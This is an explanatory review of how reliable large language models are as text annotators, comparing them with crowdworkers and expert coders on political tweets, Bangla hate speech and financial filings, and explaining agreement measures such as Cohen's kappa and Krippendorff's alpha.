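# How reliable large language models are as annotators in specialised and general domains

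## Annotation and how its reliability is measured

Annotation, or labelling, means assigning a label from a fixed set to a text or part of a text. An annotator may mark whether a tweet is about immigration, pick out the phrases in a medical abstract that name a disease, or sort the clauses of a contract by type. People did this by hand for decades, but since about 2023 researchers and companies have given much of this work to large language models (LLMs), programs such as ChatGPT that learn from very large collections of text and respond to written instructions. Early results were good, with ChatGPT outscoring paid online workers at sorting tweets and news articles in 2023. The evidence from finance, medicine and law came later and is more mixed. It is also hard to interpret because the meaning of a "reliable" label varies between studies.

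### Who labels, and for what

Labels are used to train classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples how to label new ones. Li, Pehrson and colleagues (2023), in *Performance and Agreement When Annotating Chest X-ray Text Reports*, had nine people label 200 X-ray reports as a step towards software that detects findings and decides which scans are urgent. Developers also use people's labels as an answer key, comparing a model's output with them to measure how well it does a task.

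In the social sciences, the labels are measurements. A political scientist who wants to know whether parties have become more moralising needs a person or a model to label each sentence of their manifestos as moral or not, and then analyses the counts statistically. In *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) reviewed 2,143 papers from eight leading journals and found 27 that used an LLM to measure a social concept, for 50 measurement tasks in total. The LLM annotated data in 47 of these tasks, and most often the results went into the paper's main analysis.

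Crowdworkers earn a small sum per item on an online platform and usually have no training in the subject. Trained annotators, often student assistants, learn one project's rules before they start. Expert annotators, such as physicians and lawyers, have professional knowledge of the field and cost far more. According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), recruiters were advertising pay of $400 an hour for attorneys to teach and grade AI models.

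Whoever does the annotation, researchers usually treat some set of human labels, called gold labels, as correct. A computer can check whether code runs or a sum is right, but for many tasks, as Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) point out in *ALTRA-TEST*, human judgement defines the correct label.

### From codebook to prompt

Annotators work from a codebook, also called annotation guidelines, which contains definitions, rules and examples for each label. To use an LLM as an annotator, a researcher puts all or part of the codebook into the prompt, the text the model receives. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, did this with a codebook for news reports of political violence in Pakistan. Their prompt begins with an instruction to read the definitions, read the story and give the label that fits best. It then lists twelve categories, each with a name, a short definition, clarifications,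 and examples of what does and does not belong. It ends with the story and a reminder to write only the label.

The entry for "RIOT" shows how much the details matter. A riot, under this codebook, is violent fighting between large groups, or an informal crowd that turns violent, but neither side may be a state force. A mob that beats up police officers during a raid on a gambling den is a riot in ordinary English. Under these rules it is a "violent political demonstration". The sample story concerned schoolboys who demonstrated for the release of a detained student and ended up in scuffles and gunfire with the Rangers, a state security force. Mistral-7B, a small open model, returned the demonstration label, as the rules require. (Researchers call a prompt zero-shot if it gives instructions alone, and few-shot if it adds some labelled examples.)

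Two codebooks can also define the same word differently. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, includes rallies in support of a person or cause, while the CAMEO scheme for coding political events excludes them from its protest category. A model given just the word "protest" can apply only the general meaning it learned in training.

A model given a full codebook may still not follow its definitions. When Halterman and Keith gave the categories meaningless names, or swapped the names among the definitions, Mistral-7B and Llama-8B did worse, which suggests that both relied more on the names than on the definitions. Both are small models from 2024 or earlier, so the result is better evidence that this problem can occur than of how often it occurs now. Researchers' prompts are a more persistent problem. In 29 of the 50 tasks that Desai and colleagues examined,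 the paper defined its concept with no more than a word or short phrase, and the prompt specified what to include and exclude in only four. One prompt for labelling posts as offensive (1) or not (0) did not explain what counted as offensive.

### Scoring the labels

Suppose annotators A and B read the same 100 texts and decide whether each mentions a drug side effect. Each marks 10 texts as positive, and 5 of those texts are the same.

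| | B: positive | B: negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: positive | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| A: negative | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

If A's labels are the gold labels, B has 5 true positives, 5 false positives (B marked them and A did not), 5 false negatives (A marked them and B did not) and 85 true negatives. The usual scores follow from these counts:

- Accuracy is the share of all texts with the correct label: (5 + 85) / 100 = 0.90.
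- Precision is the share of B's positives that are correct: 5 / (5 + 5) = 0.50.
- Recall is the share of the gold positives that B found: 5 / (5 + 5) = 0.50.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × 0.50 × 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.50) = 0.50.

Accuracy is high only because negatives are so common. B could have labelled every item negative and still scored 90%, with a recall of zero. F1 leaves out true negatives, so it is more informative when the positive label is rare. When there are more than two labels, researchers often compute F1 for each label and average the scores.

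None of these scores allows for luck. Chance-corrected agreement does, and it needs no gold labels, since it treats both annotators alike. For two annotators the common measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of texts on which the two annotators agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random, at their own usual rate. A and B each mark 10% of texts positive. By chance, they would both choose positive for 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01 of the texts and negative for 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81, so pₑ is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44, which means that their 90% agreement is less than half of the way from chance to perfect agreement. If each had marked half of the texts positive, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

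Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two annotators. Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha works with any number of annotators and can handle missing labels and ordered categories. For A and B it is 0.45. On all of these measures, 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

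Raw and corrected agreement can differ widely in real data. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, independently labelled texts from earlier political science studies. They agreed 90% of the time on whether passages from interviews with retired American diplomats dealt with commercial issues, but alpha was only 0.37 because positives were rare. They agreed 88% of the time on whether World Bank loan conditions concerned fiscal policy, and alpha was 0.73.

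A low alpha does not always mean that the annotations are unreliable, because a few texts can change it a lot when labels are rare. If A and B had agreed on six positives instead of five, kappa would have risen from 0.44 to 0.56. Readers therefore need the raw agreement, the chance-corrected agreement and the frequency of each label. Published work often omits some of this information. Percent agreement, which does not correct for chance, was among the most used measures in the papers Desai and colleagues collected.

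### Consistency, agreement and validity

A model is consistent if it gives the same text the same label every time. It agrees with people if its labels match theirs. Its labels are valid if they capture the concept the researcher set out to measure. A model can be consistent without agreeing with people or producing valid labels.

Consistency is the easiest aspect of reliability to test, and LLMs often do well on it. *When Do LLMs Actually Help?* (2026) describes a data-quality task in which a model labelled 200 pairs of items five times, with some randomness switched on, and gave identical answers in all five runs for 99% of the pairs. Such stability is common but not guaranteed. In *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025), models labelled texts for the distorted habits of thought that therapists look for, and Fleiss' kappa across repeated runs ranged from 0.78 for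 GPT-4 down to 0.52 for GPT-4o with more randomness. Both are older models, and they could give a text several labels, which makes an exact repeat harder. Repeating one prompt is also the narrowest check of consistency, and *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends varying the prompt and the model as well.

Consistency does not show that a label is right. A program that marked every text negative would be perfectly consistent, but it would mislabel every text that wasn't negative. In *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026) took 348 submissions to the European Commission's consultation on AI regulation, all from respondents who had also filled in a questionnaire. An LLM, Qwen3.5, rated each text from 0 to 5 for its concern with safety, with rights and with the explainability of AI systems. Five runs gave nearly identical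 scores, with an intraclass correlation above 0.99, where 1 means perfect repetition. But the scores' correlation with the same respondents' questionnaire answers was 0.03 for safety, 0.10 for explainability and 0.18 for rights.

The mismatch arose partly because the prompt asked whether the text talked about safety risks, while the questionnaire asked how concerned the respondent was. Nearly everyone who brings up safety in such a document expresses concern, so the ratings did little to separate mild from strong concern. The respondents were also writing for an audience. On a standardised scale, business associations appeared one point more concerned in their texts than in their questionnaires, while public authorities appeared 0.7 points less concerned. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina do not treat the questionnaire as the truth, and the model may have rated the public rhetoric quite well.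 But a researcher who treated the ratings as the respondents' reported opinions would have been wrong, and repeating the runs would not have revealed the mistake.

Agreement with people is better evidence than consistency, though people and models can make the same mistakes. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example in which human and LLM judges of chatbot answers both shifted towards answers with fake references or rich formatting, whether or not the answers were correct. Agreement also rises artificially when people see a model's suggestions before they decide. Annotators who receive the same suggestion agree more with one another, according to *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), and the resulting gold labels move towards the model's version of the concept. Scoring the model against those labels then overstates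 its performance.

Researchers therefore need several kinds of evidence that the labels are valid. They can check, for instance, whether the labels predict what they should or differ from labels for a closely related concept, but few do. In Desai and colleagues' collection of 50 tasks, researchers compared the LLM's output with a gold standard in 39 and reported no validation in eight. Of the 42 tasks with some validation, 28 relied on a single kind of evidence. The gold standard was sometimes small, and in one case it covered only 50 of 68,000 posts.

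### Three human benchmarks

Whether an LLM annotates as well as a human depends on which human standard a study uses. Some studies compare the LLM with crowdworkers, some with expert gold labels, and some with the level of agreement among human annotators. Summaries of the research often do not distinguish between these comparisons.

Researchers compare a model with crowdworkers by scoring both against the same gold labels, and the result depends heavily on how they combine the crowdworkers' answers. In *Crowdsourcing Ground Truth for Medical Relation Extraction*, Dumitrache, Aroyo and Welty (2017) asked 15 crowdworkers per sentence whether a medical text stated that one thing causes or treats another, and pooled the answers. Measured against the final labels, the pooled answers reached an F1 of 0.91 for "cause" and 0.97 for "treat". Medical students, with one labelling each sentence, scored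 0.84 and 0.91. Pooling cancels out individual mistakes, and a classifier trained on one randomly chosen crowdworker's answers per sentence did worse than one trained on the whole crowd's.

The setup somewhat favoured the crowd, because the "experts" were third-year students whose answers were not pooled. The gap for "cause" was also not statistically significant. Even so, a claim that a model is "better than crowdworkers" could mean that it is better than one hurried person or better than the combined judgement of fifteen.

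*Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025) scores models only against expert gold labels. It leaves out crowdworkers on the grounds that they might not label specialised texts well enough. Without a human score for comparison, it is unclear whether a model's accuracy of 70% is poor or about what a second expert would get.

Agreement among human annotators indicates how well a competent person would score. Omar and colleagues note that individual annotators disagree with the majority label of their own group. Even a competent human would therefore fall short of a perfect score, by an amount that varies from task to task. Some of that disagreement comes from ambiguous texts and rules rather than carelessness. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), which tested how well LLMs mark stretches of text, the models agreed only moderately with people, but the strongest ones matched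 crowdworkers' average agreement with one another.

A model can be better than crowdworkers and still worse than experts. *Large Language Models as Financial Data Annotators* (2024) reports that GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 were more accurate than non-expert crowdworkers but did not match domain experts. How a model compares with experts depends on their scores as well as its own. Suppose that, against expert gold labels, a crowdworker scores 60%, a model 75% and a second expert 90%. The model is well below the expert, but if the second expert had scored 76%, the same model would have been about as good as an expert.

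### What makes a task domain-specific

An educated reader can do a general-domain task from the instructions alone, but a domain-specific task requires professional or specialist knowledge. Sometimes this is only vocabulary that an annotator can look up, such as "atelectasis" (a collapse of part of the lung) in X-ray reports.

Facts that the text leaves out are a greater obstacle. According to *BioCause*, a collection of biomedical texts with cause and effect marked, linguists can reliably mark negation and speculation in such writing. But it used two experts with a background in biomedicine to mark causal links, because a link that no word in the text signals is very hard to see without wide knowledge of the field. Knowledge can also mislead annotators. The medical students in Dumitrache and colleagues' study marked a sentence as stating that haemophilia causes haemophilic arthropathy, a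 disease of the joints, because they already knew that it does. The sentence said only that someone had been the first to describe the relation between the two.

The labels in a specialised corpus can reflect professional conventions that are easy to mistake for knowledge. In *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators*, Kim, Islamaj and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mark disease names in the NCBI Disease Corpus, a collection of 793 abstracts. The corpus counts "tumor" as a disease because it relies on reference lists, such as the Medical Subject Headings, that treat "tumor" and "cancer" as synonyms. GPT-4o often skipped "tumor", which is defensible because a tumour is strictly a mass of tissue. It also struggled with "APC", which the corpus annotates as a disease although it often refers to a gene. Kim and colleagues think that experts relabelling the corpus today would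 probably choose the gene.

Writing out such conventions, which people learn in training sessions, helps an LLM annotate more accurately. With a short prompt, GPT-4o's F1 was 0.36, counting only exact matches of phrase and category. It rose to 0.46 with the corpus's guidelines in the prompt, and to 0.58 after a human expert revised the guidelines in light of the model's errors. That is still well below 0.8, the target that Kim and colleagues based on the lowest agreement among the corpus's human annotators.

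Annotating medical text does not always require a medical expert. In the study by Li and colleagues, three senior radiologists set the gold labels and six other people labelled the same reports. Their labels were scored by correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. For positive findings, a medical student scored 0.71, level with a radiologist with two years' experience. A physician from another specialty scored 0.64, and a radiographer (a technician in the imaging department) with 15 years' experience scored 0.57. With one person in each role, the ranking may reflect the individuals more than their professions, but years in medicine did not guarantee skill at this task. Similarly, in *Mining FDA drug labels for medical conditions*, a nurse and an arts graduate with long practice in annotating medical documents reached an agreement of 0.85, measured by F1.

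The field of a text does not determine how much people agree about it. In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five professional annotators label each item in seven sets of 1,500, after a trial round to clarify the guidelines. Fleiss' kappa was 0.82 for identifying medical terms and 0.45 for sorting general social texts by category. The lowest kappa, 0.39, also came from medicine, on a privacy task with only two labels.

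## ChatGPT and crowdworkers on tweets and news

Much of the early optimism about LLM annotation goes back to a comparison that three researchers at the University of Zurich ran in spring 2023. Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023), in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, gave ChatGPT and crowdworkers the same instructions for labelling 6,183 tweets and newspaper articles. Most of the texts concerned content moderation, the rules and practices by which social media platforms remove or flag posts. The rest were tweets by members of the US Congress. There were five kinds of task:

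- Relevance: is the text about content moderation or, for the Congress tweets, about politics?
- Topic: which of six topics does it discuss, such as the suspension of Donald Trump's accounts?
- Stance: does it favour keeping or repealing Section 230, the US law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post, or is it neutral?
- Problem or solution: does it present content moderation as a problem (a threat to free speech, for instance), as a solution (protection from hate speech), or as neither?
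- Policy frame: which of fourteen angles does it take, such as economy, morality or security?

The gold labels came from three political science students whom the researchers had trained, with two students labelling each text. The crowdworkers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an online marketplace for small tasks. Gilardi and colleagues admitted only workers in the United States who held Amazon's "Masters" status and had an approval rate above 90%, and two of them labelled each text. The model was gpt-3.5-turbo, which powered ChatGPT at the time. It received the students' codebook zero-shot, one text at a time, and labelled every text four times, twice at a temperature of 1 and twice at 0.2. (Temperature is a setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's output.)

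ChatGPT was more accurate than the crowdworkers on most tasks, by about 25 percentage points on average. Two crowdworkers chose the same label 56% of the time, and two students 79% of the time. Two runs of ChatGPT gave the same label 91% of the time at the higher temperature and 97% at the lower one. Each ChatGPT label cost less than $0.003, about a thirtieth of the price on MTurk.

### What the scores measure

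The students' labels counted as correct, so ChatGPT could not have scored higher than the students. Its 25-point lead over the crowdworkers means that its labels were closer to the students' reading of the codebook. Some of that reading was specific to the project. For example, a tweet by Trump that Twitter had marked as "disputed" counted as irrelevant because it was an example of moderated content and did not discuss moderation. The students were trained in such rules, while the crowdworkers and ChatGPT had only the written instructions.

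The accuracy figures also cover only the texts on which both students agreed. Average agreement was 79%, so this excluded about a fifth of the texts in a typical task, probably the most ambiguous ones. The researchers could not score ChatGPT on stance, topic and policy frame in the news articles, because their attempts to have people label the articles for these failed. These exclusions make the accuracy figures look better than they would on a full sample. It is less clear that they widened ChatGPT's lead, since the lead tended to be larger on tasks where the students agreed less (a correlation of −0.37).

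The agreement figures are easier to misread because they measure different things. The 79% is the agreement between two people, who may understand a rule differently. The 97% is ChatGPT's agreement with itself when given the same text and prompt, so it measures consistency. The human equivalent would be one student labelling the same texts twice.

ChatGPT's accuracy varied a good deal even on relevance, which has only two labels. It was 83% for the Congress tweets, 81% for news articles, 70% for tweets about content moderation from 2020 and 2021, and 59% for a new sample of such tweets from January 2023. Random guessing would be right about half the time. Gilardi and colleagues had added the 2023 tweets to check whether ChatGPT depended on texts it had seen in training. The lower accuracy could suggest that it did, but they attributed the drop to the prompt. ChatGPT mislabelled tweets about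 the suspension of particular users, and the instructions gave no examples that would have helped. On the other task with 2023 tweets, it did much better than the crowdworkers.

### Other early comparisons

A few months earlier, *Is GPT-3 a Good Data Annotator?* (Ding, Qin and colleagues, 2022) had tested GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, as a source of training data. GPT-3 labelled 3,000 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Ding and colleagues trained BERT, a much smaller language model, on these labels and tested it on sentences that people had labelled. BERT's accuracy was 87.75%, compared with 88.47% after training on 3,000 human labels. With 6,000 GPT-3 labels, its accuracy reached 89.29%, and those labels cost about a tenth as much as the 3,000 human ones.

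The same method failed on a task with 64 labels, in which GPT-3 had to name the relation between two things in a sentence, such as a country and its head of government. Ding and colleagues tried five prompts, and BERT's F1 after training on GPT-3's labels was close to zero with each. This was partly because the prompt had room for only one example per relation, and BERT had only 384 labelled sentences to learn from, or six per relation. Even human labels gave an F1 of only 0.34 with 704 sentences, but 0.85 with 12,800.

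Neither study could show a model doing better than the people who set the gold labels. Törnberg (2024), in *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers*, avoided this problem by choosing a task with a known answer, guessing a politician's party from a single tweet. The US sample had 500 tweets from the two months before the 2020 election, half by Republicans and half by Democrats. GPT-4 was right 93.4% of the time. Three researchers with doctorates in political science or related fields averaged 83.0%, and their majority answer was right 86.0% of the time. Individual crowdworkers averaged 80.4%, but the most common answer among ten of them was right 85.4% of the time, almost as often as the experts' majority answer.

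One tweet praised Down Syndrome Awareness Month. Two of the three experts and eight of the ten crowdworkers guessed that a Democrat had written it. GPT-4 correctly chose Republican and, when Törnberg asked for a reason, linked the message to opposition to abortion, though a model's explanation after the fact may not describe how it reached its answer. Guessing a tweet author's party depends heavily on knowing American politics, and the task has no codebook. GPT-4's score is therefore good evidence that a model can pick up unstated meaning, but weaker evidence that it can apply a researcher's own definitions. The experts may not have been specialists in the subject, since the first version of the study, *ChatGPT-4 Outperforms Experts and Crowd Workers in Annotating Political Twitter Messages* (Törnberg, 2023), used two political scientists who did not work on US politics in particular.

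That first version also shows how much a crowd's performance depends on how it is managed. In a pilot without strict quality checks, the MTurk workers did no better than chance. Törnberg then admitted only Masters, planted control questions with obvious answers and rejected the work of anyone who failed them. Other researchers who ran MTurk carefully also found a small gap. In *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* (2024), the best crowd result was 81.5%, against 83.6% for GPT-4, and combining the two gave 87.5%. A 25-point lead over crowdworkers therefore does not necessarily carry over to other projects.

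Open models, which researchers can download and run on their own computers, did nearly as well. *Open-Source LLMs for Text Annotation* (Alizadeh, Kubli and colleagues, 2023) extended the Zurich data to 9,777 texts and eleven tasks. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more accurate than the MTurk workers on all eleven tasks, and the largest open model, LLaMA-2 with 70 billion parameters, was more accurate on nine. The two studies shared some researchers and used the same kind of gold labels, so the second is not independent evidence about crowdworkers.

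Adding worked examples to the prompt had mixed effects, with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 improving on six tasks and getting worse on five. Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on labelled examples, helped much more. Just 50 of the students' labels raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by an average of 15.7%, and 100 raised it by 19.1%. So few examples probably taught the model how these students applied their codebook, rather than much about politics or English. Alizadeh and colleagues advise researchers to label 250 to 500 texts by hand, using half for fine-tuning and half for testing.

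### Reworded prompts and missing definitions

Within weeks of the first results, Reiss (2023) raised an objection in *Testing the Reliability of ChatGPT for Text Annotation and Classification*. Reiss had gpt-3.5-turbo decide whether 234 texts from German websites were news, running ten versions of the instructions ten times at each of two temperatures, for a total of 46,800 prompts. At the lower temperature, repeating an identical prompt gave nearly the same labels, with Krippendorff's alpha above 0.9, which is consistent with the 97% in the Zurich study. Changing the instructions changed the labels far more. Two prompts that differed only in using "classify" or "rate" had an alpha below 0.6, and the average across all pairs of prompts was 0.43.

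Reiss found that taking the majority label from several runs made the results more consistent. Agreement between labels from the two temperatures rose from an alpha of 0.75 with single runs to 0.91 when each label was the majority of ten runs. But taking the majority removes only random variation. If a prompt leads a model to misread the task, the majority label will probably be wrong too. Reiss did not compare the labels with human ones, so the experiment does not show which of the ten prompts worked best, or whether any worked well. The texts also contained menus and other leftovers from the web pages.

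Törnberg replied that Reiss had not measured how consistent people are, and that GPT-4's alpha on the party task was well above that of the human annotators. This answers only part of the objection, because those runs all used the same prompt and Reiss's worst results came from rewording it. The later version of his study also tested reworded prompts, and GPT-4's results stayed stable. Reiss also found GPT-4 much more consistent in a brief trial. The extreme sensitivity to single words may have been largely a weakness of GPT-3.5, though one party-guessing task is not enough to confirm this.

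Kristensen-McLachlan, Canavan and colleagues (2025) raised a second challenge, about accuracy, in *Are Chatbots Reliable Text Annotators?*, and they answer the title's question with "Sometimes". They used tweets from about 360 American news outlets and asked whether each tweet was political and whether it contained an "exemplar". In communication research, an exemplar is a person whose case illustrates a news story, but this project extended the term to anyone the tweet mentions in relation to the story. Three student assistants labelled 1,000 tweets for each question and agreed closely, at 0.86 for political content and 0.84 for exemplars.

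In identifying political content, GPT-4 matched DistilBERT, a small classifier the researchers had trained on the human labels, but DistilBERT was much better than every LLM at identifying exemplars. At worst, GPT-4 missed nine in ten of the tweets with an exemplar (a recall of 0.1), when given a generic zero-shot prompt that named the labels without defining them. In everyday English an exemplar is a model or a typical case, so GPT-4 was unlikely to apply the label as the researchers intended. But prompts with a definition generally did only slightly better, so the missing definition doesn't fully explain the poor performance.

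Some rules were missing even from the fuller prompts. The project was about US politics, so its codebook treated the few tweets on foreign news as non-political, but the zero-shot prompt that defined political content did not include this rule. A model following that prompt could reasonably have labelled a tweet about an election in Israel as political, which would have been scored as an error. A classifier trained on the assistants' labels can learn such unwritten rules from the labels themselves. Törnberg argues that this gives trained classifiers a built-in advantage whenever human labels are the standard, because they also learn to reproduce the annotators' errors. On the party task, where the correct answer did not depend on annotators, GPT-4 scored 93.4% and a BERT classifier trained on 10,000 tweets scored 80.8%.

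Researchers who need labels that match their own codebook may still prefer the trained classifier. Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues do, partly because it is free, open and easy to reproduce. The first version of their paper, *Chatbots Are Not Reliable Text Annotators* (2023), advised against using ChatGPT for substantive research, but the 2025 version advises only caution.

### Hate speech in Bangla

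Most of these results are for English. Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, tested 17 models on 5,000 social media comments in Bangla, a language with far less training data. Three graduate students labelled the comments by majority vote as offensive, sexual harassment, violence, harmful, propaganda or not hateful. The models did poorly, and even large ones often had an F1 below 0.45. None met the researchers' standard for a "human-like" annotator, which required, among other things, an F1 and a kappa of at least 0.85.

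Labels also changed with the identity the prompt gave the model. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 31% of its labels when the prompt described the annotator as a journalist in one run and not a journalist in another. Qwen 2.5, a much smaller model, changed fewer than 1% when the identity switched between "female" and "not female".

It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the language. Hasan and colleagues chose overlapping labels to see whether models would confuse them, and a violent threat can easily be offensive and harmful too. Accuracy rose when they removed labels, most of all when they removed "offensive". They did not run the same task in English. In Törnberg's study, which covered politicians in 11 countries, GPT-4 was most accurate in the United States but did better on tweets from Turkey and Poland than on those from Britain, so working in English was not a reliable advantage. The 17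 models date from early 2025 or before, so their poor scores don't show how current models would do, but they are a good reason to test a model on Bangla before relying on it.

### Newer models on the same tweets

In *JEV versus LLMs*, Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026) repeated the relevance task on the Zurich tweets with two newer models, the low-cost GPT-6 Luna from OpenAI and the open Qwen3.8-27B. They kept the published prompt where they could and again scored only the tweets on which both students had agreed.

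| Model | Tweets from 2020–21 | Tweets from January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo, in 2023 | 70% | 59% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, in 2026 | 88% | 80% |
| GPT-6 Luna, in 2026 | 91% | 84% |

The samples differ slightly from the original ones, and the newer models may have been trained on the labels, since the data have been public since 2023. But gains of 20 points or more suggest that the model's age explains much of ChatGPT's low score of 59%. The 2023 tweets are still harder than the older ones for both newer models, and they were also harder for the students, who agreed on 86% of them and 94% of the older ones. Part of ChatGPT's original drop from 70% to 59% therefore probably occurred because the 2023 tweets are harder, not because it had memorised the older ones.

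Costs have fallen as well. In *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) ran eight recent models on 3,962 of the Zurich tweets, with up to 1,000 tweets per prompt. For six of the models, putting 100 tweets in a prompt instead of one cut costs by over 80% and lowered accuracy by less than two points. Two small OpenAI models lost 27 to 36 points with the largest batches. The choice of model mattered more than batch size. The students had disagreed on 6% to 21% of the tweets, depending on the task. Their kappa was 0.88 for relevance but only 0.63 for stance, so a model's score on stance depends more on how the researchers settled the disagreements.

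LLMs also had an advantage over crowdworkers in newer work. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* reports that, across tasks from 14 political science papers, LLMs agreed with the human annotators more than crowdworkers did.

Success on one general task does not guarantee success on another, even with the same texts. In *Assessing and Refining ChatGPT's Performance in Identifying Targeting and Inappropriate Language* (2025), ChatGPT agreed with experts on whether the language was inappropriate in 16 of 17 online comments, but on whether the comment targeted someone in only eight. The experts also agreed less with one another about targeting (0.58) than about inappropriate language (0.76). Human disagreement is not always a good guide to LLM performance, though. The assistants who labelled exemplars in news tweets agreed with one another almost as well as they did on political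 content, but the LLMs did much worse on exemplars.

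## Models, crowdworkers and experts on financial filings

Company filings contain facts that banks and investors want in a database, such as who runs a company, what it earned and which firms it has bought. To extract them, an annotator labels how the names, dates and sums in a sentence relate to one another. In *Large Language Models as Financial Data Annotators* (2024), Aguda and colleagues at JPMorgan AI Research scored LLMs and crowdworkers on this task against expert labels for the same items.

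In this task, called relation extraction, the annotator sees a sentence with two items highlighted and chooses from a short list the relation that the sentence states between them. For a company and a date, the list has three options: the company was formed on that date, an acquisition took place on that date, or neither. One sentence gives the date the Mississippi Power Company was incorporated and a later date on which it was admitted to do business in a state. Crowdworkers mistook the later date for the founding date. Avoiding that mistake takes careful reading and a rough idea of what incorporation means, but not professional experience in finance.

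### GPT-4 and the MTurk workers

Aguda and colleagues gave GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and the open model MPT Instruct 3,598 test items from REFinD, a collection of labelled sentences from filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. They tried six types of prompt at two temperatures. With the same instructions as the MTurk workers, GPT-4 chose the gold label for 64.6% of the items, compared with 40.7% for the workers. This 24-point lead is almost the same as ChatGPT's lead on tweets and news in the Zurich study.

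The crowdworkers' score is so low that they may have done worse than an annotator who answered "no relation" every time without reading the sentences. That label, which also covers relations not on the list, is the gold label for 1,953 of the 4,300 items in REFinD's full test set, so such an annotator would be right 45% of the time. Among the 3,598 items in the comparison, the share could be anywhere from 35% to 54%, depending on which items the researchers left out.

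The way the sentences were chosen may explain some of this. In *REFinD*, Kaur, Smiley and colleagues (2023) searched millions of candidates for phrases that often signal a relation, such as "net revenue" or "served as". The search also returned sentences that seem to express a relation but should be labelled "no relation". A hurried worker will get many of these wrong, even though always answering "no relation" would get them all right.

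Kaur and colleagues left correct "no relation" answers out of the F1 scores for their own classifiers, but GPT-4's 64.6% includes them. "No relation" items are also common outside finance. *Conservative Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that "no relation" is the gold label for 79.5% of the items in TACRED, a well-known collection of news and web sentences.

Prompts worked best when they included examples from the same group of relations as the item, so that a model labelling the relation between a company and a date saw other sentences about companies and dates. But at least one example, a sentence about a company called LecTec in the one-shot prompt for dates, had an incorrect label. The results for that prompt are therefore a poor guide to how much a correct example can help.

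Aguda and colleagues also combined the labels of several models into ensembles. The ensembles of two models scored exactly the same as the first run of one model alone. With only two votes, every disagreement is a tie, and the identical scores suggest that one model's label was used to break every tie. These results are therefore not evidence for or against combining models, which requires at least a third vote or some way of weighting the two.

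### Where the gold labels came from

To build REFinD, Kaur and colleagues recruited 1,209 MTurk workers to label sentences from 2016 and 2017 filings. For the 2016 filings, two workers labelled each item, and a third joined if they disagreed. For the 2017 filings, the number of workers per item matched the number of label options. The researchers weighted each vote by the worker's "trust score", a measure of past accuracy that gave partial credit for choosing a label close to the right one. Finance experts then reviewed the results and settled the gold labels.

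A linguist and a financial expert checked the labels on a random 5% of the items. They found errors in 6% of the labels overall. The error rate was 14% for pairs of companies, 13% for a company and a sum of money, and only 1% for a company and a date. Kaur and colleagues used the check to correct labels, so the published version may be somewhat more accurate. Even a 6% error rate is far too low to explain why GPT-4 got more than a third of the items wrong.

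But the errors in REFinD's gold labels may not be random. Its rules distinguish a company's employees, such as its chief executive or a manager, from people who only sit on its board, who count as a "member of" the company. Some of the gold labels for board members contradict this rule, and Aguda and colleagues count the models' answers to those items as errors, so a model that followed the written rule would lose points. Five of the six researchers on the 2024 study had also helped to build REFinD, so they presumably knew its rules well, but the study was not an outside check on its labels.

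This history also makes the crowd's 40.7% hard to interpret. When the experts reviewed REFinD's labels, the share of items with low confidence (below 0.5 on the researchers' scale) fell from 11% to 3.5%, which suggests that they corrected a minority of labels. If they had overturned about six in ten of the crowd's pooled answers, the change would probably have been much larger. The 40.7% may therefore come from individual workers' answers, or from a cruder pooling method than the weighted vote. Aguda and colleagues do not state how they combined the crowdworkers' answers.

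The comparison with experts has a different weakness. As in the Zurich study, the people who set the gold labels have no score of their own. The 6% error rate gives a rough ceiling, since an expert who made no mistakes would have matched about 94% of the gold labels. Two experts working separately would probably agree less often than that, because it is easier to approve a label than to choose one from scratch. GPT-4 at 64.6% was almost certainly below expert level, but nobody can say by exactly how much. (REFinD has since become a test for newer models, for example in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*.)

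### How much of the difficulty is finance

Kaur and colleagues trained 14 classifiers on REFinD, all much smaller than GPT-4, and the results suggest which relations are hard. F1 was above 0.70 for general relations such as a person's job title or employer, or the location of a company's headquarters. It was below 0.30 for "shares of", "cost of" and "member of", which Kaur and colleagues describe as specific to finance.

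A shortage of examples explains part of this gap. "Cost of" had only 16 training sentences, while "employee of" had 1,733. But "shares of" and "member of" were harder to learn for some other reason, since they had 286 and 441 sentences and both scored far below "headquartered in", which had 135.

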